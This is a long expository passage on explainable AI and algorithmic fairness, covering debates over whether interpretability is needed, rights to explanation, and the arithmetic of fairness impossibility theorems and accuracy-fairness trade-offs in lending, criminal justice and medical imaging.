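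Buijsman argues that such procedures may themselves depend on explanations. If the lender shows an applicant her data, she can correct a wrong income figure. But if she accepts the figures and objects to how the model combined them, she has to know how it did so. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have proposed a procedure in which people suggest a different decision rule and the system has to produce a justification for its own. Buijsman replies that with an opaque model, nobody is sure where the existing rule separates approvals from refusals. He adds that an alternative rule isn't better merely because it would approve this applicant. Explanations might also help developers correct the model's mistakes, although he concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking, since developers have few ways to change a neural network besides retraining it.

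### The non-discrimination problem

Krishnan agrees that organisations should prevent discrimination but argues that they can do so largely by examining outcomes and training data. A lender could compare the error rates for men and women, look for prejudice in its old records, and test the model on artificial applicants. Developers also have techniques for reducing bias once they find it. Nobody needs to follow the model's calculations to do any of this. Buijsman, who thinks the conclusion is fair, says Krishnan describes interpretability as "one tool among many which may prove useful against discrimination".

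Krishnan claims that interpretability is not *necessary* for preventing discrimination. It could still be useful, and even the easiest method. A case in which an explanation exposed discrimination therefore refutes the claim only if critics can also show that examining the outcomes and the training data would have missed it.

How much evidence this takes depends on how strong the claim is. A single success is enough to prove that some lenders can prevent discrimination without interpreting their models. The claim that every kind of discrimination leaves a trace in the outcomes or the data is much stronger, and one counterexample would refute it. The most useful version is that auditors with ordinary amounts of time and data do as well without interpretation as with it. Researchers could test this by building discrimination into several models and asking two teams to find and remove it. Both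 teams would get the outputs and the training data, but only one could study the models' inner workings. If that team regularly succeeded where the other failed, this version of the claim would be false. A tie would be weaker evidence, because planted discrimination may be easier to find than discrimination nobody suspects.

To compare outcomes for men and women, the lender must know or estimate each applicant's sex. Biased records can hide unfairness in such a comparison, so Krishnan includes the training data in the search. Buijsman points out that these methods are not guaranteed to reveal every problem in practice.

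It is also hard to say where interpretation begins. An auditor might change only "female" to "male" on an application and run the model again. She would learn something about why the model refused the applicant without looking inside it. Krishnan counts tests of which features a model responds to among the alternatives to interpretability, but many developers would call this test an explanation. Krishnan also doubts that "interpretability" has a precise meaning, and if it has none, neither does the claim that a lender can do without it. It would be clearer to ask what an auditor needs access to: past outputs, training data, the ability to run the model on new cases, or its internal calculations.

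Full access would not be enough either. An auditor who sees that a scorecard deducts ten points from part-time workers knows the rule exactly. To find out whether the rule burdens women without good justification, she still needs figures on who works part time and how often part-time workers default.

### Weighing a model against human judgement

The reconciliation problem arises when a person and a model assess the same case. Suppose a loan officer judges 80% of applicants correctly, the model judges 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right for 72% of applicants (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong for 2% (0.2 × 0.1). When they agree, they are therefore right 72 times out of 74, or about 97% of the time. They disagree on the remaining 26% of applicants, and the model is right in 18 of every 26 of those cases.

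The 97% figure assumes that the officer and the model are independent. If they rely on the same credit file, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement means less. Krishnan argues more generally that agreement between a person and a model should increase confidence in the conclusion when they use different evidence. If they use the same evidence, agreement can suggest that people are handling it sensibly, but it is not fully independent support. She argues that the lender can find out which situation it is in by examining the training data and testing which features the model responds to, again without following the model's steps.

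Buijsman doubts that this is enough to resolve disagreements. If the officer and the model both considered an applicant's irregular income, but only the officer would approve the loan, a list of features does not show whether the officer or the model gave that income the right weight. Two officers who disagreed in this way would ask each other for their reasons. Agreement can also mislead, since an officer and a model with the same prejudice will often agree.

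A lender that always followed the model would be right 90% of the time. If it could tell whether the officer or the model was right in every disagreement, it would be right 98% of the time, because both are wrong about only 2% of applicants. Explanations are valuable for reconciliation to the extent that they close this eight-point gap. They could also widen it if they persuaded officers to overrule the model when it was right.

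In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working well beyond the data its developers used, or prevent clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. Like Krishnan, he judges interpretability by what it is for, but he thinks opacity can harm joint decisions.

Krishnan mentions two more possible reasons for wanting interpretability. The first is that scientists may use a model to discover what causes a disease, which a prediction alone does not tell them. For them, an explanation is close to the goal itself. This is not true of a lender that only wants to know who will repay, though it may be closer to true if the lender wants to advise people how to avoid default. The second reason is that the public may refuse to accept opaque models, partly because experts have said that models should be explainable.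 This could be a practical reason to provide explanations even if people would be justified in believing the outputs without them.

Babic and colleagues question whether understanding leads to trust. They imagine a simple system for allocating donated organs that weighs all the right factors but also cuts the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car by a tenth. People who understood the system would trust it less. The example casts doubt on whether transparency will make AI more popular, but it also shows why transparency is worth having, since patients would surely want to know about the rule.

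### What decision-makers owe the people affected

In the arguments so far, explanations help the lender make good decisions. Other philosophers hold that the lender owes the applicant an explanation. Buijsman describes several of their arguments. In 2022, Kate Vredenburgh argued for a right to explanation based on *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to represent her own interests. Before a decision, an applicant needs to understand the rules so she can pursue her goals within them. Afterwards, she needs to know what happened so she can have mistakes or unfairness put right. Bram Vaassen argued in the same year that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals and preferences.

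Another argument for explanations, made by Lazar in 2024, concerns legitimate power. AI systems create new power relations and strengthen existing ones, and he thinks explanations give the people subject to that power a counterweight to it. This helps to protect individual liberty, equal relations between people and collective self-determination.

These arguments do not all call for the same information. Vredenburgh's applicant needs to know about her own case, and soon enough to act on it. Citizens who want to control how banks use AI may learn more from an account of the whole system. Krishnan's question also applies here. If an applicant only wants to plan, the lender can tell her to pay off $2,000 of debt and apply again, without saying why the model links debt to default. She needs more information to contest the refusal. If the model refused her because of her age, an explanation would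 not help her plan, but it may give her a reason to complain.

*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) begins with a real complaint. In 2016 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Bank of America had refused a credit card to a Californian named Joseph, although his FICO score was 820 out of 850. The bank wrote that it had based its decision partly on a different score, from SageStream. Joseph asked SageStream how it had calculated the score but could not get a satisfactory answer. SageStream used a neural network and data that credit scores do not usually include, such as phone and utility account records.

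Leben argues that explanations are valuable to people like Joseph as evidence of whether a decision was fair. *Positive evidence* of fairness is a change within the applicant's control that would have led to approval. The easier the change, the stronger the evidence, so "you would have got the loan if you had paid off 2,000 dollars" is better evidence than if the amount were 5,000 dollars, and much better than if the applicant had also needed a new career. *Negative evidence* is that changing an irrelevant trait, such as the applicant's sex, would not have led to approval. Both rest on the idea that it is fair to treat people differently only because of things that were plausibly under their control. On this view, it is unfair for a lender to use the education of an applicant's parents, however well it predicts repayment.

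Positive evidence is weak on its own. Under Model 2, which wrongly flags 45 good female borrowers and only 5 good male ones, the lender might truthfully tell every refused woman that she would have got the loan with less debt, even though a man with the same debts might have got it. Negative evidence is meant to rule this out, but critics object that race and sex are not single features that can be changed without changing anything else about a person. Leben replies that the test changes the features that best predict the trait. The lender then has to decide which features those are. If it leaves out part-time work, for example, it may miss the main way its model disadvantages women.

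Both kinds of evidence come from comparing a real application with altered versions of it. A lender can make this comparison even with an opaque model, by rerunning it on the altered versions. Leben therefore gives a reason to explain decisions to applicants, but little reason to insist on interpretable models.

### Justification in place of transparency

Babic and colleagues think that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification, not an explanation. In their view, a decision should be judged by whether there are good reasons for it, whatever caused it. They draw a comparison with American appeals courts, which review a trial judge's decision by asking whether the stated reasons are sound and do not try to discover what really moved the judge. Similarly, a patient who is low in the queue for a kidney should be told why that is the right place for him, given how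 much he and others need a transplant and how likely each operation is to succeed. Babic and colleagues expect people to do this moral reasoning and are sceptical of attempts to automate it.

Some defenders of this view go further and argue that a good justification makes transparency unnecessary. They say an applicant has grounds to challenge a decision only if it fails to meet the right standards, and that the model's inner workings do not affect whether it meets them. In their view, if there are good reasons to refuse a loan, it does not matter that the model reached the same answer by using a proxy.

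The danger is that a lender can find a respectable reason for almost any refusal. It might tell a woman that her debts are more than 35% of her income, which is a sensible limit, while lending to men whose debts reach 45%. Each refusal letter would look reasonable by itself. Defenders reply that auditors can compare the lender's justifications across many cases, and that a transparent model would need regular audits too. They also say that only the human decision has to be fair. An officer who holds everyone to the same limit acts fairly, even if the model's advice is unfair. But this is true only if she is willing to overrule the model. If she approves whatever it recommends, her decisions will be as unfair as its recommendations.

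A justification can also hide a mistake. If the model refused an applicant because her file contained a stranger's unpaid bill, but the lender justified the refusal by her irregular income, she would argue about her income and never mention the bill. Showing her the file might solve this without any explanation of the model, but if the file had several hundred entries, she would need to know where to look. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeals court should consider evidence that a trial judge took a bribe. The same exception seems reasonable for a model that relied on someone else's debts, but a lender can make it only if it can find out what the model relied on.

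### Publishing the design of the system

Another proposal is to explain the system rather than its individual decisions. In 2021 Loi and co-authors called this *design publicity*, and Buijsman made a related proposal in 2024. The organisation would publish the goals of its system, how designers turned those goals into something a computer can measure, and how well the system meets them. It would also report any biases and how well human oversight and appeals work.

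For the lender, this would mean disclosing that its model predicts late payments as a proxy for default, or that Model 2 wrongly refuses 11.25% of good female borrowers and 1.25% of good male ones. Women could use these figures to protest against the model without anyone having to interpret it. But a woman the lender had refused could not tell from them whether she was one of the 45 good borrowers. Buijsman concludes that publicity helps people defend their interests against the system as a whole but does not give them enough to challenge an individual decision.

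A strict duty to explain would stop organisations from using opaque models for high-risk decisions, because nobody can yet explain such models properly. Buijsman does not think they have to stop. He proposes limiting what the models do, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model. A lender might, for example, use a model to find missing documents or likely errors in an application and leave the judgement of risk to an officer. This could make the lender's decisions less accurate if the model assesses risk better than the officer. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque model leads to better results, despite being hard to oversee and correct, there is no objection to it based on outcomes. The objections based on self-advocacy and legitimacy would remain.

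### How one refused loan raises all three problems

Ruth, a self-employed decorator, applies for a loan, and the lender's model recommends refusing her. The lender has tested the model thoroughly on self-employed people and found that it is nearly always right about them, so the loan officer is justified in believing that Ruth would probably default. But the model's few mistakes could still mostly affect women, and Ruth doesn't know why it recommended refusing her.

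Now suppose the lender has focused on preventing discrimination instead. Its model makes each kind of mistake equally often for men and women, and does not use sex or any proxy for it. The model could still be barely more accurate than a coin toss. The officer would then have no good reason to believe its prediction about Ruth, and Ruth would still not know what the prediction was based on.

The lender could also replace the model with a ten-line scorecard and show Ruth that she lost points for working part time. She would then know exactly why the lender refused her, but the scorecard might predict default poorly, and the rule about part-time work might be indirect discrimination.

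So a lender can solve any one of the problems without solving the other two, but in practice one discovery may help with all three. If an explanation showed that the model had counted a year's career break as a year of missed payments, Ruth would know what to contest, the officer would know not to trust the score, and the lender would have found a likely source of discrimination against mothers. Auditors might have found the same error by comparing outcomes for people with and without career breaks, if one of them had thought to do so.

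## What mathematics shows about conflicts between accuracy and fairness

A lender that wants to prevent discrimination by comparing outcomes for different groups has to decide what to compare. In 2016 and 2017, several teams of researchers proved that precision, false positive rates and false negative rates usually can't all be equal across two groups if one has a higher base rate than the other. The core of their proofs is simple arithmetic, which applies to loan officers as much as to computer models.

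### Why unequal base rates lead to unequal errors

Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply for loans. Half of the younger applicants and a fifth of the older ones would default. The lender's model has a precision of 70% in both groups and misses 30% of the people in each who would default.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Defaulters missed | 150 | 60 |
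| Good borrowers flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Good borrowers not flagged | 350 | 740 |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

A younger person who would repay is four times as likely to be refused as an older person who would repay. This gap follows from the other figures, even though nobody designed the model to produce it. To derive it, let $N$ be the size of a group, $p$ its base rate, $PPV$ the precision (positive predictive value), and $FPR$ and $FNR$ the false positive and false negative rates.

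1. There are $pN$ defaulters, and the model flags a share $1-FNR$ of them, so the number of true positives is $pN(1-FNR)$.
2. For every true positive there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false positives. At a precision of 70%, that is three for every seven.
3. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of good borrowers, $(1-p)N$.

Putting these together gives

$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$.

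If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ. It is 1 for the younger applicants and one quarter for the older ones. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to explain why COMPAS wrongly flagged more Black defendants than white ones even though its precision was similar for both. In the data she studied, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending.

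The lender can still choose which quantity to leave unequal. If it lowered the younger group's false positive rate to 7.5% and kept precision at 70%, it would have to miss 82.5% of younger defaulters. Chouldechova found that COMPAS would similarly have had to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders. The lender could instead raise the older group's false positive rate to 30%, but it would then refuse 180 more good borrowers without helping anyone younger, and precision in the older group would fall to 37%. A better model for younger applicants would avoid both problems. With a false positive rate of 7.5% and a false negative rate of 30%, its precision would be about 90%. Precision would still differ between the groups, but this time because the lender had made fewer mistakes.

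Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may be the best choice in at least some cases. In her data, even a small difference in precision allowed a wide range of error rates.

### The theorem about risk scores

The identity applies to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. They considered three conditions:

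- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who would default have the same average score in each group.
- People who would repay have the same average score in each group.

The last two conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The proof starts from calibration. Among 100 people who score 30%, the scores add up to 30, which is also the number of defaulters. All the scores in a group must therefore add up to the number of defaulters in it. Let $x$ be the average score of people who would repay and $y$ the average score of people who would default. For the younger and older applicants respectively,

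$500x + 500y = 500$ and $800x + 200y = 200$.

The first equation gives $x = 1-y$ and the second gives $x = (1-y)/4$. Both can be true only if $y=1$ and $x=0$, so every defaulter must score 100% and everyone else zero. If prediction is imperfect and defaulters average the same score in both groups, good borrowers in the two groups get different average scores. If defaulters averaged 60%, for example, good borrowers would average 40% in the younger group and 10% in the older one.

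When base rates are equal, the two equations become the same and the conflict is no longer inevitable. The lender can then always meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score can't tell borrowers apart. A more informative score may still fail the conditions. In Hedden's coin example, the base rates were equal, but people who got heads had an average score of about 69% in room A and 52% in room B.

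Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration. Calibrated scores must average 50% among the younger applicants and 20% among the older ones, so the two groups can't have the same average score. A useful model can't combine demographic parity with equal error rates either. If it refuses a share $T$ of defaulters and a share $F$ of good borrowers in each group, refusing the same share of both groups requires $0.5T + 0.5F = 0.2T + 0.8F$. This holds only if $T = F$, which means the model refuses good borrowers at the same rate as defaulters. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the earlier results from particular combinations of measures to every finite checklist of fairness criteria.

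### How large the conflict is, and whether it can be avoided

These theorems rule out exact equality, which is a demanding standard. If 21% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones defaulted, with precision and false negative rates as before, the false positive rates would be 8.0% and 7.5%, a difference few people would call a serious injustice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But they did not measure how far real systems depart from the conditions or recommend which condition to give up. That choice is a moral question, which a proof that the conditions conflict cannot settle.

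It would also be a mistake to read the theorems as showing that fairness conflicts with accuracy. They concern conflicts between measures of fairness, and perfect accuracy is one way to escape them. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, made this connection more precise. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, they proved that

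*score gaps between groups + miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × difference in group shares*.

The score gaps are differences in average score between groups of people with the same outcome. Both terms on the left are weighted sums. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. The last term compares the share of younger people among defaulters (500 of 700, or 71%) with their share among good borrowers (500 of 1,300, or 38%). The choice of model does not change this difference of 33 percentage points.

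Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". Halving the mean squared error of the lender's model halves this budget. A fairness adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and an adjustment that increases the error also increases the total. In this sense, a more accurate model is also fairer. But the total is a net figure, in which unfairness to younger people at one point can cancel out unfairness to older people at another. A more accurate model could therefore have a smaller total and still do worse on the measure a particular critic cares about.

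The impossibility also depends on having a yes-or-no target. Suppose that borrowers repay anything from none to all of a loan, with every amount equally common, and that the lender can tell only whether someone will repay more than half. The lender predicts that people in the lower half will repay 25% and people in the upper half 75%. Older people make up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half age makes no difference to repayment. The predictions are then calibrated for both age groups, and any two people who repay the same amount get the same prediction. Both conditions hold even though older people repay more on average and the predictions are far from perfect. The example is adapted from one without borrowers that Elzayn and Goldin constructed to show that the theorem does not automatically apply when the target is an amount, though real data are unlikely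 to be so tidy.

Another assumption is that base rates are fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study what happens if people change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. They describe a two-stage procedure in which the organisation first equalises error rates, partly by making some decisions at random, and then changes what a decision is worth to each group until both groups behave alike. For instance, a lender might offer younger borrowers a lower interest rate so that more of them find it possible or worthwhile to repay. Once base rates are equal, precision and error rates can be equal too.

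The drawback is that two people who receive the same decision may face different consequences because of their group. Penn and Patty show that this difference in consequences is sometimes, but not always, necessary. Their procedure works only to the extent that incentives affect behaviour. For example, an interest rate has little influence on a borrower who defaults because she has lost her job.

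*Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's predictions with those it would make in an imagined world where a protected trait has no causal influence on the outcome. In the paper's fictional example, a bank gives Amina a 30% chance of repaying a mortgage, but her chance would be 97% in a world without gender discrimination. The paper also reports a result by Leininger and others that several common measures of fairness all hold at once in such a world. However, the estimate depends on a diagram of what causes what, and may be badly wrong if the diagram is wrong. The bank would also be lending to Amina in the actual world, where her chance of repaying might really be 30%. Hellman's argument about compounding injustice raises the question of whether the bank should lend to her anyway.

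### What a fairness constraint costs

There is a simple reason why a fairness requirement cannot improve the best accuracy that a lender can measure on its data. If a school wants to find its tallest pupil, it will not find a taller one by searching only one classroom. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, states the same point about models. Let $H$ be all the models a lender could use, $H_C$ the ones that meet the fairness requirement, and $L(h)$ the measured error of model $h$. Since $H_C$ is part of $H$,

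$\min_{h \in H_C} L(h) \geq \min_{h \in H} L(h)$.

The requirement doesn't reduce accuracy if one of the most accurate models already meets it. Model 1 and Model 2 from the first example were both 90% accurate, so a lender that required equal error rates for men and women could reject Model 2 and use Model 1 without losing accuracy. Many different models often have nearly the same accuracy on a task, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. Fazelpour therefore warns against assuming in advance that fairness reduces accuracy. A constraint *binds* when it rules out all of the most accurate models, and measured accuracy falls only in that case.

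The argument also applies only to the data used to choose the model. On new applicants, a constrained model might do better than an unconstrained one if the constraint stopped it from fitting chance patterns in the old records.

A similar argument explains why the most profitable policy is to use one threshold for everyone. The lender in the first example makes $1-7p$ on average from a borrower with risk $p$, which is why its best threshold was about 14%. Suppose it instead accepts women with risks up to 20% but men only up to 10%. It then approves a woman whose risk is 18%, losing 0.26 on average, and refuses a man whose risk is 12%, giving up an average profit of 0.16. Approving the man instead of the woman would keep the number of loans the same and make the lender 0.42 better off on average. It can keep making such exchanges until the two thresholds are equal.

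This argument holds only if the scores are calibrated within each group. If a score of 18% meant a real risk of 12% for women, the lender would be right to use a higher threshold for them. The argument also assumes that a given mistake is equally bad whoever it affects.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that fairness requirements can change a court's best rule for deciding which defendants to detain before trial. If the court aims only to prevent violent crime and limit the number of people in jail, the best rule is a single risk threshold. If it must also detain the same share of each race, or have the same false positive rate for each, the best rule generally sets a different threshold for each race.

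They then estimated the size of the trade-off using records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race, and compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants. The table compares three fairness requirements with a single threshold. "Low-risk" detainees are people whom the single threshold would have released.

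| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Low-risk people among those detained |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The increases are relative, so 9% means 109 violent crimes for every 100 under the single threshold. The single threshold avoids these increases, but it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

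Neither set of figures is inevitable. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a court could reduce errors by collecting better data, or make each error less harmful by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. The estimates also come from one county and one model, and they would change if the court detained more or fewer people.

A single threshold and calibrated scores do not guarantee fair treatment, as another of their examples shows. Suppose that 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and that a court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. A malicious designer uses all the available information to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores it for white defendants and gives all of them a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated for both races and the threshold is the same, but the court detains some Black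 defendants and no white defendants.

Nobody could detect this from the scores and outcomes alone, because the white defendants' risks might really be impossible to tell apart. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that auditors need to inspect the algorithm as well as its decisions. This gives some support to the view that preventing discrimination requires looking inside a model. But an auditor with the defendants' files could also detect the problem without interpreting the first model, by training a second one and finding that it separated high-risk from low-risk white defendants.

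### What changes when the records are wrong

Every result so far assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose a health service wants to offer extra care to everyone who needs it. It serves 1,000 people in a town and 1,000 in remote villages, and 300 people in each group need care. Its records identify all 300 in the town but only 150 in the villages, because the other 150 have never seen a doctor. One model reproduces these records exactly, and another identifies everyone who needs care.

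| | Model that matches the records | Model that finds everyone in need |
|---|---|---|
| Townspeople flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Villagers flagged | 150 | 300 |
| Accuracy on the records | 100% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy against the truth | 92.5% | 100% |

The two models disagree about 150 people out of 2,000, which accounts for the missing 7.5% in each case. According to the records, the first model makes no mistakes in either place, while the second wrongly flags 150 of the 850 villagers who do not need care. In fact, the first model misses half the villagers who need care. An auditor who relied on the records would therefore choose the wrong model, and checking for equal error rates would only make her more confident in that choice.

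Demographic parity does better here because it requires no information about outcomes. It would require the service to offer care to the same share of townspeople and villagers, which would exclude the first model and allow the second. But it would also allow the service to keep the first model and choose another 150 villagers at random. Only about 26 of them would need care, and accuracy measured against actual need would fall to roughly 88%. A fairness constraint can correct for bad records only if the model has some other way to identify the right people.

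Crime records have the same weakness. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as law-abiding probably did reoffend. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than another, measured error rates can be misleading. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this is less of a problem for their estimates, because other research found that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matches what victims report.

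In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan used simulations to study how errors in records affect the apparent conflict between accuracy and fairness. They created artificial data with known true outcomes, then changed some outcomes to the disadvantage of one group. They also did this to the COMPAS data, treating the original records as true. They trained several models on the altered outcomes, some with a requirement close to demographic parity, and measured their accuracy against both the altered and the true outcomes. The fairer models sometimes looked less accurate when measured against the altered outcomes, as earlier studies had found, but they were more accurate than a model trained without regard to fairness when measured against the true ones. Their advantage grew as the records became less accurate.

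This result follows partly from Wick and colleagues' assumption that the true outcomes were equally common in both groups, which meant that any model that favoured one group had to be making mistakes. A fair model could still be inaccurate, since random guessing is also fair in this sense. When they tested the models on COMPAS data with unequal base rates, the fairness requirement improved accuracy against the true outcomes only when the records were biased enough. With less bias, it reduced accuracy. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, valued its ideas but were dissatisfied with its experiments.

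Wick and colleagues also simulated *selection bias*, in which the people in the training data are unrepresentative. Two standard fairness methods then overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A method that also used data on people with unknown outcomes avoided this, because those people were representative. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and concludes that one of the standard methods, reweighting, which gives some records more weight than others, does deal with selection bias but fails when the outcomes themselves are biased. Either way, an organisation has to know what is wrong with its data before it can choose a remedy.

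Later work has moved beyond fully simulated data. *ABCFair* (2024) compares fairness methods on a dataset about school performance that contains both biased and unbiased labels. Making models fairer reduced their accuracy when measured against the biased labels, but increased it when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to offer the best compromise on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so an organisation that compares methods using biased labels, as is usual, could choose the wrong one.

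Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that even a small proportion of wrongly changed labels can harm a model's results for a disadvantaged group. With fairly weak label bias, leaving the group out of the training data was sometimes better than including it with bad labels.

Changing a model's inputs may be more promising. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then added points for men and subtracted points for women. They trained models on the altered scores using *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. They left gender out of the inputs, but another model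 could predict it from the embeddings almost perfectly.

The models therefore learned the bias. If the altered scores gave men two extra points and took two from women, the researchers' formula implies that a model would add about 3.6 points to the gap between male and female versions of the same application. The researchers then replaced the embeddings with hundreds of criteria chosen by experts, such as past coursework and work experience, and had a language model rate each application on them. Models trained on these ratings produced smaller gaps between groups and selected students with higher original scores. This is evidence that interpretable inputs can improve both fairness and accuracy, although the researchers had added the bias themselves and knew its form.

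An organisation with only its own records does not know how they are biased. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to look for signs of bias in the data used to train programs that outline objects in images, such as tumours in medical scans. Parikh and colleagues train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and check whether its confident predictions disagree with the human labels more often for one group. They warn that such disagreements may be the model's mistakes. The method would also work poorly on the health service's records if they left out villagers so consistently that a model learned to leave them out too.

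Independent evidence is safer where someone can collect it. In hiring, researchers can run an *audit study*, sending employers applications that are nearly identical except for a sign of race or sex, such as the name. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and others that resampled hiring records to give each group the same base rate. The result appeared to achieve parity on the usual measures, but audit data showed a remaining disparity of about 10%.

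## How large the trade-offs are on real data

A fairness requirement can lower measured accuracy, but the proof of this does not establish by how much. The estimated loss was considerable for the Florida court records, but other experiments have found much smaller losses, and some methods have improved fairness and accuracy together. The results depend on what the model predicts, how many people it selects and how well it worked before anyone tried to make it fairer.

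### Programmes that can help only a few people

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied four cases in which an organisation cannot help everyone at risk and uses a model to choose whom to help.

| Place or organisation | What the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people with past mental health needs who may return to jail | White and non-white people |
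| San Jose, California | Rental buildings likely to have serious safety violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | 10,000 students likely to drop out, from about 300,000 | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
| DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding charity | 1,000 teachers' requests likely to go unfunded | Poorer and richer schools |

The first three cases came from work with governments, and the last used public data so that others could repeat the analysis. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision and fairness by comparing *recall* across groups. Recall is the share of those at risk whom the model selects, or one minus the false negative rate. They trained many models on past data and chose one that performed well. They set a separate threshold for each group to equalize recall while keeping the total number selected the same, and tested the result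 on a later period.

Without this adjustment, recall in Kansas was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by at most one percentage point in any of the four cases.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a programme has 500 places, and 1,000 white people and 400 Black people are at risk.

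| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Places for white people | 400 | 350 |
| White people at risk who get a place | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 195 of 1,000 (19.5%) |
| Places for Black people | 100 | 150 |
| Black people at risk who get a place | 55 of 400 (13.75%) | 78 of 400 (19.5%) |
| Precision | 275 of 500 (55%) | 273 of 500 (54.6%) |

Of the 50 white people who lose a place, 25 were at risk, compared with 23 of the 50 Black people who gain one. The programme reaches only two fewer people at risk because people just above and below the threshold have similar risks. If only 10 of the 50 newly selected people had been at risk, precision would have fallen to 52% and recall would still have been unequal.

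Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this partly explains their results. They expect larger trade-offs where a programme can select more people, or where the data predict risk much less well for one group. In Kansas, however, precision hardly changed at any programme size they tried. They also tried choosing a different model for each racial group. This more complicated method was less reliable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population, probably because a model chosen on so few people partly fits chance patterns.

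### Later results on tables, images and text

Some newer evidence suggests a larger trade-off. *Tabular foundation models* are large models that developers train in advance on many tables of data and then apply to new ones. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the two most accurate of these, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, were also among the least fair. The best available combinations of accuracy and fairness lay close to a straight line, so equal gains in fairness reduced accuracy by about the same amount. The paper compares the average results of different models across many tasks, whereas Rodolfa and colleagues moved the thresholds of a single model that selected few people, so its findings do not contradict the results from Kansas or El Salvador. But they are a reason not to assume that fairness requires almost no loss of accuracy whenever the data come in a table.

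A small change in overall accuracy can also hide larger changes for particular people. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods of reducing bias on tabular data. All eight tended to raise the selection rate for the disadvantaged group and lower it for the advantaged one. One method cut the advantaged group's average rate from 48.9% to 46.2%. Earlier studies of images and language had more often found *levelling down*, which is harder to defend because it narrows the gap between groups by making the model worse for both.

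Results on medical images are mixed. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* found that models underdiagnosed 63–80% of patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31–41% of those aged 75 to 90. A method designed to remove information about age cut this gap by 79% in the model MedImageInsight and lowered its AUC, a ranking measure on which chance scores 0.5, by only 0.011. The same method was unreliable on another model, BiomedCLIP. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models*, which reports the same underdiagnosis rates, gives a possible reason. BiomedCLIP's AUC for younger patients was only 0.508, so it barely distinguished those who were ill from those who were not. Closing the gap would therefore mean flagging more young people almost at random.

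Sometimes accuracy holds up only because the fairness method has little effect. In an experiment with chest X-rays, *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) gave fairness increasing weight during training. The AUC barely changed, but fairness did not improve much either. *FairMedFM* (2024) found that existing methods had limited effects on medical imaging models, and that the trade-off varied from model to model. A fairness method can even make a model less fair. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope describes a pneumonia detector whose gap in recall between men and women grew from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points because the method helped men more.

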